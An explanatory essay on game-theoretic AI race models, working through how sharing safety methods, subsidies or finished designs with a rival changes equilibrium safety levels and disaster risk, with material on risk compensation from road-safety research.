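# What AI race models predict when one side makes safety cheaper for its rival

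## How a race model works

An AI race model uses mathematics to describe a contest in which two or more sides, usually states or companies, try to be first with a powerful AI system. Each side can improve its chances by taking less care over safety, but if the winning system fails badly, everyone is harmed, including the losing sides. Researchers use these models to work out how much risk the sides will accept when each follows its own interest, and what would make them accept less.

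A state with good methods for testing and assuring military AI could share them with a rival, which could then make its own systems safe at lower cost. The rival might use the saving to build safer systems. It might also use it to get ahead, and the first state might then cut its own precautions to keep up. Which effect is larger depends on the details of the race, which a model makes explicit.

Race models use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have applied it to patent races since the late 1970s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of the pace of AI development, builds on that work and on the AI race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in the 2010s.

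### Two states and a battle-management system

Two states, for example, might each be building AI agents for battle management. These agents follow the fighting, propose plans and help commanders choose and strike targets. The AI strategy that the US Department of War (2026) issued in January includes such a project, called Agent Network.

Each state starts with a capability (x), which is what it could achieve in the race if it spent nothing on safety. Capability depends on computing power, engineers, money and battlefield data. Each state then picks a safety level (s), the probability that the system it deploys causes no disaster. A disaster is certain at s = 0 and impossible at s = 1. For example, a group of AI agents might mistake a rival's military exercise for an attack and start a war neither government wanted.

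Safety measures reduce how much of its capability a state can use, because testing takes months and agents that must wait for human approval act more slowly. The capability that remains is the state's performance (k), which determines its chance of winning. In the January strategy, the Secretary of War tells officials to remove obstacles in testing and certification and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what its makers intend.) According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a later strategy for AI on warships and with Marine Corps units adopts the same judgement. In a race model, this means accepting lower safety (s) to get higher k. That makes sense if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, or if defeat would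 be nearly as bad as the disaster.

### The first model: the better performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, reduced the problem to a few lines. Any number of teams can take part, but two are enough here. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is

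k = x − s

The team with the higher performance always wins. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its system works, and there is a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser's precautions affect the outcome only through the pressure they put on the winner.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both teams. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − η to a team, where η (eta) is enmity. At enmity 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, while at enmity 1 it considers the rival's win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards the rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

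Enmity in the model depends partly on hatred, but it can also be high because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two bitter rivals developing the next fighter jet have low enmity in the model because they have little to lose by coming second. The same states would have high enmity if they were racing for a weapon that could decide a war.

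Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it compares defeat with disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes among its limitations that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, which would put enmity below 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows a disaster to be worse than a safe win is good. It presents this as a departure from the earlier model, but the departure is smaller than it looks, because rescaling the payoffs gives an enmity of W/(1 + C). Here W is the share of the prize that the loser misses and C is how bad a disaster is, both measured against a safe win worth 1. If a state would lose everything by coming second (W = 1) but thinks a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 4), its enmity is only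 0.2. In these models, a government that fears disaster far more than defeat has low enmity, however much it dislikes its rival.

### Adding luck

Real races do not always go to the better performer. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep capability, safety, enmity and the equation k = x − s, but make the winner a matter of probability. Side 1's chance of winning is

P₁ = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

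Here exp(z) means the number 2.718… raised to the power z, and m is the decisiveness of the race. Each side's chance of winning depends only on m and the difference between k₁ and k₂. When k₁ and k₂ are equal, each side has an even chance. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, the side ahead wins about 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and more than 99 percent at m = 50. At m = 0, each side has an even chance regardless of performance. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which is therefore a special case of this one.

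Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which research will pay off. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and a government might have gained nothing from extra effort. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for American officials to forecast how long a working weapon would take. A small lead then mattered much more, so by their account the race had become more decisive.

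Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the formula for contests ranging from lawsuits to wars, as an alternative to formulas in which the ratio of the two sides' efforts determines each side's chance of winning. Under a ratio formula, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose if its opponent commits anything, whereas Hirshleifer's formula leaves it some chance. In his formula, extra effort also raises a side's chance of winning most when the two sides are equal, which fits the military experience that going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more brings an enormous gain. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, calls the resulting model of military conflict canonical.

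Because of that steepness, cutting safety in an AI race raises a side's chance of winning most when the sides are level. At m = 10, giving up 0.01 of safety in an even race raises that chance by about 2.5 percentage points. The same cut adds less than 0.1 percentage points for a side trailing by 0.5 in performance.

The formula for winning and the three payoffs together give what side 1 can expect from the race:

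u₁ = P₁·s₁ + (1 − P₁)·(1 − η)·s₂

The first term is the value to side 1 of winning safely, and the second is the value to side 1 of its rival winning safely. Disasters are worth 0, so they add no term. Side 1 chooses s₁ to make the total as large as possible. A lower s₁ raises P₁, side 1's chance of winning, but makes a win worth less on average because more wins end in disaster. Side 2 faces the same problem with the roles swapped.

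### Where each side stops

Modellers predict what the two sides will choose by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. An equilibrium is only guaranteed to be stable, and it can be bad for everyone in it.

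The equilibrium takes a simple form when the race is perfectly decisive and each side knows the other's capability (what the sides know changes the result). Call the side with more capability the leader and the other the laggard, and let Δ (delta) be the gap between their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × min(1, Δ/η)

The "min" only keeps safety from going above 1. Armstrong and colleagues had already derived the leader's half of the result.

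Suppose the leader has a capability of 1 and the laggard 0.8, so Δ = 0.2. Let enmity be 0.5, which means each side considers the other's victory half as bad as a disaster. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the laggard chooses half of that, 0.2. The leader wins, so the disaster risk is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, even though both sides would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

If both teams start at full safety, the laggard can expect 0.5, the value it puts on a rival's safe win. If the laggard cuts its safety to just under 0.8, it moves in front, and a win at that level is worth almost 0.8, so it makes the cut. The leader can retake first place with a small cut of its own, the laggard responds with another, and so on down to the equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet of this kind as one way real teams might get there.

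To overtake the leader, the laggard has to set its safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's, because 0.2 is the capability gap it must make up. Winning is worth the laggard's own safety level, and losing is worth half the leader's. When the leader is at 0.7, the laggard gets almost 0.5 by winning and 0.35 by losing, so it cuts safety. When the leader is at 0.4, the laggard gets just under 0.2 by winning and 0.2 by losing, so it has nothing to gain from cutting further and stops. In general, it stops when the leader's safety level s satisfies s − Δ = (1 − η)s, or s = Δ/η, where Δ is the capability gap and (1 − η)s is what the laggard gets by losing.

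The leader's reasons are different. At safety levels of 0.4 and 0.2, both sides perform at 0.6 and the leader narrowly wins. The leader would still win at 0.39, but with a more dangerous system, while at 0.41 it would lose to the laggard's system with a safety level of 0.2, and its payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The laggard could raise its safety without lowering its payoff, since it is losing anyway. But then the leader could raise its own safety and still win, and at that higher level the laggard would again do better by overtaking.

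Other values of the gap and of enmity give very different races:

| Capability gap (Δ) | Enmity (η) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the hardest to believe. Two exactly equal sides cut safety until disaster is certain and both get nothing, though each could have expected 0.75 at full safety. This result comes from assuming that the tiniest lead always wins, which makes the race easy to solve but exaggerates the danger of a close contest. If luck also affects who wins, the payoff formula gives two equal sides an equilibrium safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. At η = 0.5, this is 0.4 for m = 10 and full safety for any m of 4 or less.

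The model also assumes that only the winner's safety level counts, which errs in the opposite direction. Both states would probably field battle-management agents whoever was ahead, so the loser's safety level should count too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include it, the race usually becomes more dangerous, because each side takes fewer precautions when part of the benefit goes to the other. Safety can fall by a quarter if both sides' precautions carry equal weight, enmity is 0.5 and neither side knows even its own capability.

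### The fixed price of safety

In both models, each side also chooses only once, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can hold back a risky technology until they have learned to make it safer. The most important limitation for studying the effects of safety help is the equation k = x − s, in which each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, for both sides and at every level of safety. The equation has no separate term for the performance lost per unit of safety that could be lowered for one side before solving the model again.

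The nearest substitute is μ, the maximum capability, which Bova and colleagues interpret as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is high, a team typically gives up a smaller part of its performance for the same safety, and Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk falls as μ rises. But μ is the same for both teams, and Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines it. A higher μ also widens the typical gap between the teams, which lowers the risk by itself. μ therefore cannot represent one state giving testing methods to another.

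Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a puzzle that the equation also cannot express. In it, researchers make a breakthrough in AI safety and tell every relevant company and government how to use it, yet several years later companies deploy systems that are just as risky as before.

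## What it means to lower a rival's cost of safety

The cost of safety (c) is the performance a side gives up for one more unit of safety. In the equation k = x − s, c is always 1. A testing method, a subsidy and a finished system each change something different, so they can lead to different race outcomes, even though all three might seem to make safety cheaper for a rival.

### Four kinds of cheaper safety

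In the strict sense, a side's cost of safety falls when it loses less performance for each unit of safety. Suppose a state needs ten months of field trials to raise the safety of its battle-management agents by one step, and a new method of simulated exercises gives the same assurance in eight. Each step now takes a fifth less time, so c falls from 1 to 0.8. Sharing a test method usually lowers the cost of safety in this sense.

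AI researchers often call the cost of safety the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take the term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the marginal cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. In these terms, c is the tax rate and c × s is the total tax.

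Other writers mean the total cost of safety work rather than the rate per unit of safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, describes the alignment tax as the computing power and time that safety work takes up. It argues that the United States and China are choosing to minimise this tax, but a state can do that by doing less safety work, whatever the tax rate. Roussel and colleagues also treat safety as a tax on capability, but they give governments only two options, to pause at a safety level of 1 or to race at 0.85. In a model like that, a lower tax rate matters only if it leads a government to pause instead of race.

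A low rate does not guarantee that anyone adopts a safety measure. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of political feasibility but may not account for most of it.

Help can also lower the risk at the same performance. A better test might take as long as the old one but catch faults that the old one missed, so a state that changed nothing else would field an equally fast but safer system. Modeling Cooperation draws this as an upward shift in the curve that shows the highest performance possible at each safety level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a similar quantity, the safety yield, which is the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research adds. In its main scenario, raising every lab's yield by 25 percent would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75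 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs speed up, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

A safety subsidy lowers the price of what goes into safety work, such as computing power, engineers' time or test ranges. It saves the recipient money but need not change how much performance is lost per unit of safety. The recipient may also use the subsidy for something else, because the chips that run safety tests can train a more capable system just as well. Jensen and colleagues describe this as a moral hazard, where the giver cannot control how the recipient uses the help.

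A state could also hand over a finished safer design, such as a complete set of battle-management agents with human approval built in. The rival then receives one combination of safety and performance, but its cost of safety for every other system it might build stays the same. If the rival is holding back a risky technology until it can make it safer, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues, a safer design would end the wait. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different kind of transfer, in which the leader shares technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. That transfer does not lower the laggard's cost of safety.

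Any of these kinds of help can be one-sided, making safety cheaper for only one side, or common, making it cheaper for both. The breakthrough in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle is common help. *Information in risky technology races* suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader, a one-sided form of help, in races where the losers can also cause a disaster.

A state that shares a test method it already uses gives one-sided help, even though both sides have the method afterwards. Its own cost of safety fell when it adopted the method, so sharing lowers only the rival's cost.

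### A worked example with unequal costs

Emery-Xu and colleagues list the fixed, linear trade-off between safety and performance among the restrictive assumptions of their model. A small change relaxes part of it:

k = x − cs

Each side now has its own cost of safety, c₁ for the leader and c₂ for the laggard. Everything else stays the same as in the perfectly decisive race where each side knows the other's capability. The formulas and figures below illustrate the effects of this change. They build on the model published by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, but neither paper reports them.

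Take the laggard's best reply first. If the leader chooses safety s₁, it performs at x₁ − c₁s₁. The laggard can beat that only if it spends less than c₁s₁ − Δ on safety, where Δ is the capability gap. The highest safety level at which it can win is therefore just under (c₁s₁ − Δ)/c₂. As before, the laggard stops trying to overtake when winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing, which gives it (1 − η)s₁:

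(c₁s₁ − Δ)/c₂ = (1 − η)s₁

The leader's best reply is the safety level that solves this equation, since the laggard would overtake at any higher one. Solving for s₁ gives

leader's safety = min(1, Δ / (c₁ − (1 − η)c₂))

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × leader's safety

If c₁ is no larger than (1 − η)c₂, the laggard never gains by overtaking and the leader can be fully safe. When both costs equal 1, the formula reduces to the published Δ/η.

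The table uses the earlier race, with capabilities of 1 and 0.8 (so Δ = 0.2) and enmity of 0.5. Help lowers a side's cost of safety from 1 to 0.8.

| Who has cheaper safety | c₁ | c₂ | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Performance of each side | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Laggard only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
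| Leader only | 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Both sides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Helping only the laggard makes the race more dangerous. Before the help, the laggard had a safety level of 0.2 and narrowly lost. With safety a fifth cheaper, it saves 0.04 of performance at that level, enough to take the lead. It could raise its safety to almost 0.25 and still win, so if the leader did nothing, the help would make the laggard's system safer. But the leader would rather cut its own safety a little than lose to a system that dangerous. The laggard then cuts its safety too, and the cuts continue until the leader is at 0.33 and the laggard at 0.17. By the end, the laggard has put the whole saving into performance and given up some safety as well. Both sides' expected payoffs also fall, the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.17.

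The change in the lead matters more here than the saving itself. If both sides chose the same safety level s, the leader would be ahead by Δ − (c₁ − c₂)s. When only the laggard's cost falls to 0.8, this lead shrinks as safety rises and disappears at full safety, so the leader can no longer be careful without risking its lead. When only the leader's cost falls, its lead grows with safety, from 0.2 at no safety to 0.4 at full safety. When both costs fall, the lead stays at 0.2, but the laggard must set its safety 0.25 below the leader's to overtake, up from 0.2 before.

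Whether sharing a method raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on who already had it. If an outside researcher publishes a new method and both sides adopt it, the risk falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If the leader developed the method and already uses it, the risk starts at 0.33, and sharing the method with the laggard raises the risk to 0.50. If the laggard developed the method and shares it with the leader, the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

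Helping the laggard can be riskier when enmity is low. At η = 0.2, the leader is fully safe when both sides' safety costs are 1. If the laggard's cost falls to 0.8, the leader's safety drops to 0.56 and the disaster risk rises from 0 to 0.44. A less hostile laggard takes more precautions, so it saves more when precautions become cheaper. At η = 1, the laggard takes no precautions, so a small cut in its safety cost makes no difference.

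### When the help is very large

In the original example, with enmity at 0.5, the disaster risk keeps rising as the laggard's cost falls further. But once that cost is below 0.3, there is also an equilibrium in which the laggard wins at full safety and the risk is 0.

If the laggard's cost of safety is 0.25, it performs at 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 when fully safe. The leader can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.45, and a win at that level is worth less than 0.45 to it. Letting a perfectly safe rival win is worth 0.5, so the leader accepts defeat. The leader makes the same choice whenever the laggard's cost is below 0.3.

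The dangerous equilibrium still exists at a cost of 0.25, with the leader's safety at 0.23 and the disaster risk at 0.77. The laggard cannot escape it by moving to full safety alone, because the leader, with a performance of 0.77, would still win. With the same help, the risk could therefore be either 0 or 0.77, and the model does not determine which.

The leader needs much less help to reach full safety if the help goes only to the leader. It reaches full safety once its own cost of safety falls to 0.7, with the laggard's still at 1. If the help goes to both sides equally, both costs must fall to 0.4.

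### The same race with other kinds of help

Suppose the help adds 0.1 to a side's safety at every level of performance, without changing how much performance it gives up for another unit of safety. A side with capability x and safety s then has performance x − (s − 0.1), or (x + 0.1) − s, so the help affects the race exactly as 0.1 of extra capability would.

If both sides receive the free safety, the gap between them and the leader's safety of 0.4 stay the same. Both sides' performance rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the disaster risk is still 0.60. This is one way to get the outcome in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle. If only the laggard receives the free safety, the gap narrows to 0.1 and the risk rises to 0.80. If only the leader receives it, the risk falls to 0.40.

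Shared help lowers the risk to 0.50 if it cuts the cost of each unit of safety by a fifth, but has no effect if it adds the same amount of safety everywhere. The claim that a method "makes AI safer at no cost in performance" could mean either.

A finished design works differently again. Suppose the laggard receives a system with a safety level of 0.9 and a performance of 0.5, and cannot modify it. The leader already performs at 0.6, so the laggard would lose with the new system, and the original equilibrium does not change. If the design instead performs at 0.65, the laggard can win with it. The leader would have to cut its safety below 0.35 to retake the lead, and it does better by accepting the rival's win, which is worth half of 0.9, or 0.45, to the leader. The disaster risk then falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

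In this example, a safer design helps only if it is also good enough to win, and a state may not want to give a rival such a design. The result also depends on the laggard using the design as delivered. If the laggard could remove the human approval steps to make the agents faster, it would have gained extra capability, and the leader would have to respond.

### Subsidies for computing power

Jensen and colleagues study a more detailed race, in which each side buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A third party sets the price, for example by offering one company a discount on cloud computing.

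In their model, a side that spends Y units of computing power on performance and Z units on safety gets

k = B·Yᵇ

z = A·Zᵃ / k^θ

Here k is performance as before, and z is the amount of safety the side produces, which gives a safety level of s = z/(1 + z). For example, z = 1 gives s = 0.5, and z = 9 gives s = 0.9. A and B measure how productive the side is at safety and performance work. The exponents a and b determine how quickly output grows with computing power. At an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling computing power doubles output.

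The parameter θ (theta) sets the size of the safety tax. Each 1 percent increase in performance lowers z by about θ percent, because a more capable system is harder to make safe. The tax can be negative when only safe systems perform well. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable.

Side 1's chance of winning is k₁/(k₁ + k₂), a ratio formula. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0, a disaster costs each side d, and each pays r per unit of computing power. In the main version, either side can cause the disaster, so side 1 expects

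u₁ = s₁s₂·k₁/(k₁ + k₂) − (1 − s₁s₂)·d − r(Y₁ + Z₁)

In the alternative version, only the winner can cause it. If we ignore the cost of computing power, the same rescaling used for Roussel and colleagues' payoffs gives an enmity of 1/(1 + d) here.

No simple formula gives the equilibrium, so Jensen and colleagues compute it. Their program starts with a guess for each side's spending, finds each side's best spending given the other's last choice, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. The procedure can fail to settle, although they report that it works well in practice. They accept a claim if it holds at every point in a finite set of parameter values, so their findings are patterns in numerical experiments and have not been proven in general.

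A price cut for two identical sides makes the race safer if θ is below a/b and more dangerous if θ is above it. If a side doubles its spending on both safety and performance, z is multiplied by 2 to the power a − θb. When a and b are both 0.5, z rises by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and falls by 29 percent if θ is 2. Cheaper computing power lets both sides increase safety and performance together, so the race becomes safer only if the extra safety work more than offsets the danger added by higher performance.

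A small discount for only one side can raise the risk, but a large enough one brings the probability of disaster as close to 0 as one likes, provided that a disaster harms the sides (d above 0). The rival becomes practically unable to compete, and the favoured side can spend its cheap computing power on safety. Similarly, in the worked example, moderate help to the laggard makes matters worse, while very large help makes a fully safe outcome possible. Jensen and colleagues caution that their result assumes the sides want performance only in order to win. A state that valued more capable weapons for their own sake might keep spending on them after its rival had stopped competing.

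### Which side to subsidise

Most real subsidies would be too small to end the competition, so it matters who gets them. Jensen and colleagues compare two sides that differ only in B, with one twice as productive as the other at performance work. The subsidised side pays half price for computing power.

If either side can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the less productive side is better. Both sides are then willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap would push the weaker one to invest less. If θ is high, both are reluctant to invest in safety, and subsidising the more productive side is better because a bigger lead eases the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ shown, giving no subsidy is better still. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive side is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case with a positive safety tax. Helping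 the leader is also better in the worked example, where only the winner's safety counts.

In this model, whether a subsidy should go to the more careful side depends on why that side is careful. A side may be careful because it believes safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two sides' beliefs are far enough apart, it is better to subsidise the side that thinks safety is expensive than the one that thinks it is easy. If their beliefs differ only moderately, subsidising the less careful side can be better.

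A side may also be more careful because it would suffer more from a disaster (a higher d). In that case, it is often better to subsidise the less careful side, because a side cuts corners to keep up with a subsidised rival, and the careful side does this less. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post on the same model, finds the same pattern in several cases even when the careful side is also more productive at safety work. The post suggests that this may depend on the assumption that any side can cause a disaster, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues does not make.

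These results are about cheaper computing power, which a side can use for either safety or performance. A shared test method is closer to an increase in A, the productivity of safety work. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, another post in the same series, finds that raising A for both sides increases both safety and performance in a version of the model without the θ term. The sides collect the prize only if there is no disaster, so a safer race makes it worth spending more to win. Raising B instead increases performance but does not change safety.

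Sharing a method for safety work therefore looks better in this model than sharing a general input, at least when both sides receive it and higher performance does not make safety harder. The giver of a subsidy could instead attach a condition to it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, one author's summary of the research, concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that a discount for sides that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

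## Why safer technology can lead one actor to take more risk

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team gives up safety only because it might otherwise lose. A team with no rival would win at any level of performance, so it would choose a safety level of 1 no matter how much safety reduced its performance. Outside the model, people often take risks when they aren't competing with anyone. A driver who speeds on an empty road to get home sooner may drive even faster with better brakes. This kind of risk compensation requires only one actor who gains something by taking more risk.

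### One developer and no rival

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* reduces the problem to a single developer, such as an AI company. Other people do an amount of safety work, S, and the developer then chooses C, which combines how capable its AI system is with how widely it deploys the system. C is closer to performance in the race models than to capability, because the developer chooses it. The system then either causes a catastrophe at once or is safe. The developer does no safety work of its own, so it has none to cut back in response to S.

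The probability of survival, which is the safety level s, is

s = exp(−C/S)

Survival is certain at C = 0. The probability of survival falls as C increases and rises with more safety work. It depends only on the ratio of C to safety work, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth C + v. Here v is how much better the developer considers life without the technology than a catastrophe. (Trammell writes it as k, which stands for performance in the race models.) He measures C by its benefit to the developer, so one more unit of C adds exactly one unit of value. The developer's expected payoff is

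u = (C + v) × exp(−C/S)

A small increase in C raises the first factor by a proportion of 1/(C + v) for each unit added, and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/S. The developer keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

C = S − v

If S is below v, the developer does not deploy at all. Above that point, the survival probability is exp(−(1 − v/S)), which falls as S rises whenever v is positive. For v = 1, the figures are:

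| Safety work (S) | Developer's choice (C) | Survival | Survival if C were 1 | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% | 1.89 |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 92% | 4.80 |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would be 78 percent if the developer carried on as before. But the developer takes more risk, so the chance is 47 percent, lower than before the extra safety work. The developer has made no mistake, since its expected payoff has risen from 1.21 to 1.89. Someone who cared only about avoiding the catastrophe, though, would prefer that the extra work had not been done.

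The developer responds this strongly because v is fixed. Doubling S halves the proportional loss from another unit of C, so the developer raises C until C + v has doubled. With v = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises C + v from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3. If v is 0, C only doubles, and survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work others do. If v is negative, meaning the developer considers life without the technology worse than a catastrophe, safety work does raise survival. At v = −1, survival rises from 14 percent at S = 1 to 29 percent at S = 4. Trammell thinks a positive v is more typical.

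This result does not require the exponential formula. If s = 1 − C²/S and v = 0, the developer chooses C so that the survival probability is two-thirds at every S.

Trammell explains the result through prices. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots become cheaper and people can afford more of them, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes. In his model, capability plays the role of carrots, because doubling S lets the developer have twice as much C at any given survival probability. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so safety work improves it only at higher levels of C, which gives the developer a reason to raise C.

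Safety work avoids this problem if it helps moderately capable systems but not stronger ones. Suppose S is 2, and a new method gives systems with C up to 1 the protection of S = 4 but does nothing for more capable ones. The developer stays at C = 1, because going further would lose the new protection, and the chance of survival rises from 61 to 78 percent. Trammell recommends looking for this kind of work, though he notes other reasons to make the most capable systems safer.

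### The performance limit

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can always gain by raising C, but most technologies have a performance limit beyond which more risk brings no worthwhile benefit. If C cannot go above 3, the developer's choices are the same as before up to S = 4, where survival is 47 percent. Beyond S = 4, C stays at 3 and all further safety work raises survival, which reaches 61 percent at S = 6 and 78 percent at S = 12.

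The chance of survival therefore falls and then rises as safety work increases. It is lowest where S equals the performance limit plus v, which is 4 in this example. Until S reaches that point, the developer is below the performance limit and turns each improvement into more capability. After that, it already has all the capability it can use, so further safety work makes survival more likely. Even at S = 12, a catastrophe is more likely than at S = 1, when the developer deploys nothing.

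Air travel has gone down one side of the U and up the other. Trammell writes that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Flying recklessly would give passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video. In motor racing, by contrast, driving slightly faster can noticeably raise the chance of winning, so drivers usually have more to gain from a safer car.

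Real limits are more gradual than a cap at 3. As the benefits of capability level off, an actor still gains a little by going further, so safer planes, for example, might lead people to fly slightly more.

Technical progress can also raise the limit. If the limit rises from 3 to 11 while S stays at 12, the developer goes to 11 and the chance of survival falls from 78 to 40 percent. One reader objected to Trammell that AI developers were not holding back much out of concern for safety. If so, safety work would lead them to take little extra risk. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance that this would change as AI became more capable and more dangerous.

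### Seeing the improvement and responding to it

The developer also has to notice that its technology has become safer, because it chooses C based on what it believes S to be. In the table, v is 1 and S starts at 2.

| Situation | True S | Believed S | C | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new safety method | 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| The developer judges the method correctly | 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
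| It sees only half the improvement | 4 | 3 | 2 | 61% |
| It does not notice the improvement | 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| It overrates a weaker method | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 30% |

Misjudgement can therefore help or harm. The worst case is a method that raises the developer's estimate of safety more than it raises actual safety. If the developer instead makes a constant error, always believing S to be twice its true value, and there is no performance limit, survival is 37 percent at S = 1, 22 percent at S = 2 and 17 percent at S = 4. Survival is lower at each of these values than for a developer that judges S correctly, but it still falls as S rises.

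Testing methods can correct such errors. If the true S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, it chooses C = 3 and survival is 22 percent. If a test reveals the true value, the developer cuts C to 1 and survival rises to 61 percent. Trammell suggests using evaluations of AI models to inform decision-makers who underestimate the risk. A state that gives a rival better tests may therefore make the rival more cautious, if the results are worse than it expected.

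Road-safety researchers similarly distinguish between how safe drivers are and how safe they feel. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes a model by Klebelsberg in which roads become more dangerous when drivers' feeling of safety grows faster than their actual safety. For example, better visibility at a junction may encourage drivers to cross it so much faster that accidents increase.

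People may even respond to protection they are not thinking about. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had volunteers wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Helmet wearers scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the experiment. Such unconscious associations probably have less effect on a government that reads test reports before it deploys a weapon.

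Even an actor that sees the improvement needs time to build or deploy more, and until it does, the extra safety work lowers the risk. Swedish drivers also took time to adjust after their country switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), car insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks before returning to normal, and road deaths were back to their old level after two years. The usual explanation is that drivers took more care while the roads felt dangerous, then relaxed as they got used to the change. A study that stops too early can miss such a response.

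### Drivers and car safety rules

The best-known evidence comes from American roads. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required seat belts for all occupants, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in the mid to late 1960s. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, used US accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate what would have happened without the rules.

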